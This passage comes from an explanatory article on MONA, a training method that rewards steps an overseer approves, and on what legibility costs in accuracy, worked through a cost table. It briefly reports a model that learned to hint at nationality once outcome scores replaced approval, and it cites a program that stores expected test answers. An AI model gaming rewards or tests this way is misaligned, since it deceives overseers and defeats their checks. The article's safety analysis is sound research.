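Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to reduce performance, because a model can learn only those long-term strategies whose steps make sense to the overseer. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. Such a move would be hard to learn from human approval, because it looked like a blunder to experts before it turned out to be brilliant. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think monitoring is the better first defence.

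The approval also has to be independent of results. When a score from playing out the rest of the task replaced the approval, the model learned to hint at nationality again. MONA doesn't prevent a bad step that earns a high reward by itself, such as a program that stores the expected answer to each test, so a person still has to catch such steps.

### When a loss of accuracy is worth it

All of these methods raise the question of how much accuracy it is worth giving up to make output easier to correct. Some invented numbers show what the answer depends on. Suppose that 10 percent of a system's reports contain a fault, that the reader misses 30 percent of these faults, and that a fault she finds takes 60 minutes to repair. A fault she misses costs 300 minutes of trouble later. The expected cost per report is

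fault rate × (share found × repair time + share missed × cost of a missed fault)

which is 0.10 × (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 300) = 13.2 minutes. Now suppose that a divided format cuts a repair to 20 minutes but raises the fault rate to 15 percent.

| Format | Fault rate | Faults missed | Repair time | Expected cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 10% | 30% | 60 minutes | 13.2 minutes |
| Divided | 15% | 30% | 20 minutes | 15.6 minutes |
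| Divided, with free repair | 15% | 30% | 0 minutes | 13.5 minutes |
| Divided, and faults easier to find | 15% | 20% | 20 minutes | 11.4 minutes |

Cutting the repair time by two thirds doesn't make up for the extra faults, and neither would cutting it to zero. Missed faults account for 9 of the 13.2 minutes in the undivided format, and faster repair doesn't reduce that time. In the divided format, finding a fault that the reader would have missed saves 280 minutes, seven times the 40 minutes that the shorter repair saves on each fault she finds.

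The divided format breaks even if the reader misses about 24 percent of the faults instead of 30. If it doubled the fault rate, as happened when the legibility tax lowered accuracy from 80 percent to 60, she could miss only about 16 percent for it to break even. For readers who miss fewer than one fault in six in either format, the divided one is better at a fault rate of 15 percent even if it doesn't help them find more faults.

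Extra reading time could still reverse the result. The reader has to read every report, including the 85 percent without a fault, and the best case in the table saves only 1.8 minutes per report. If the divided format takes two minutes longer to read, the reader loses time overall.
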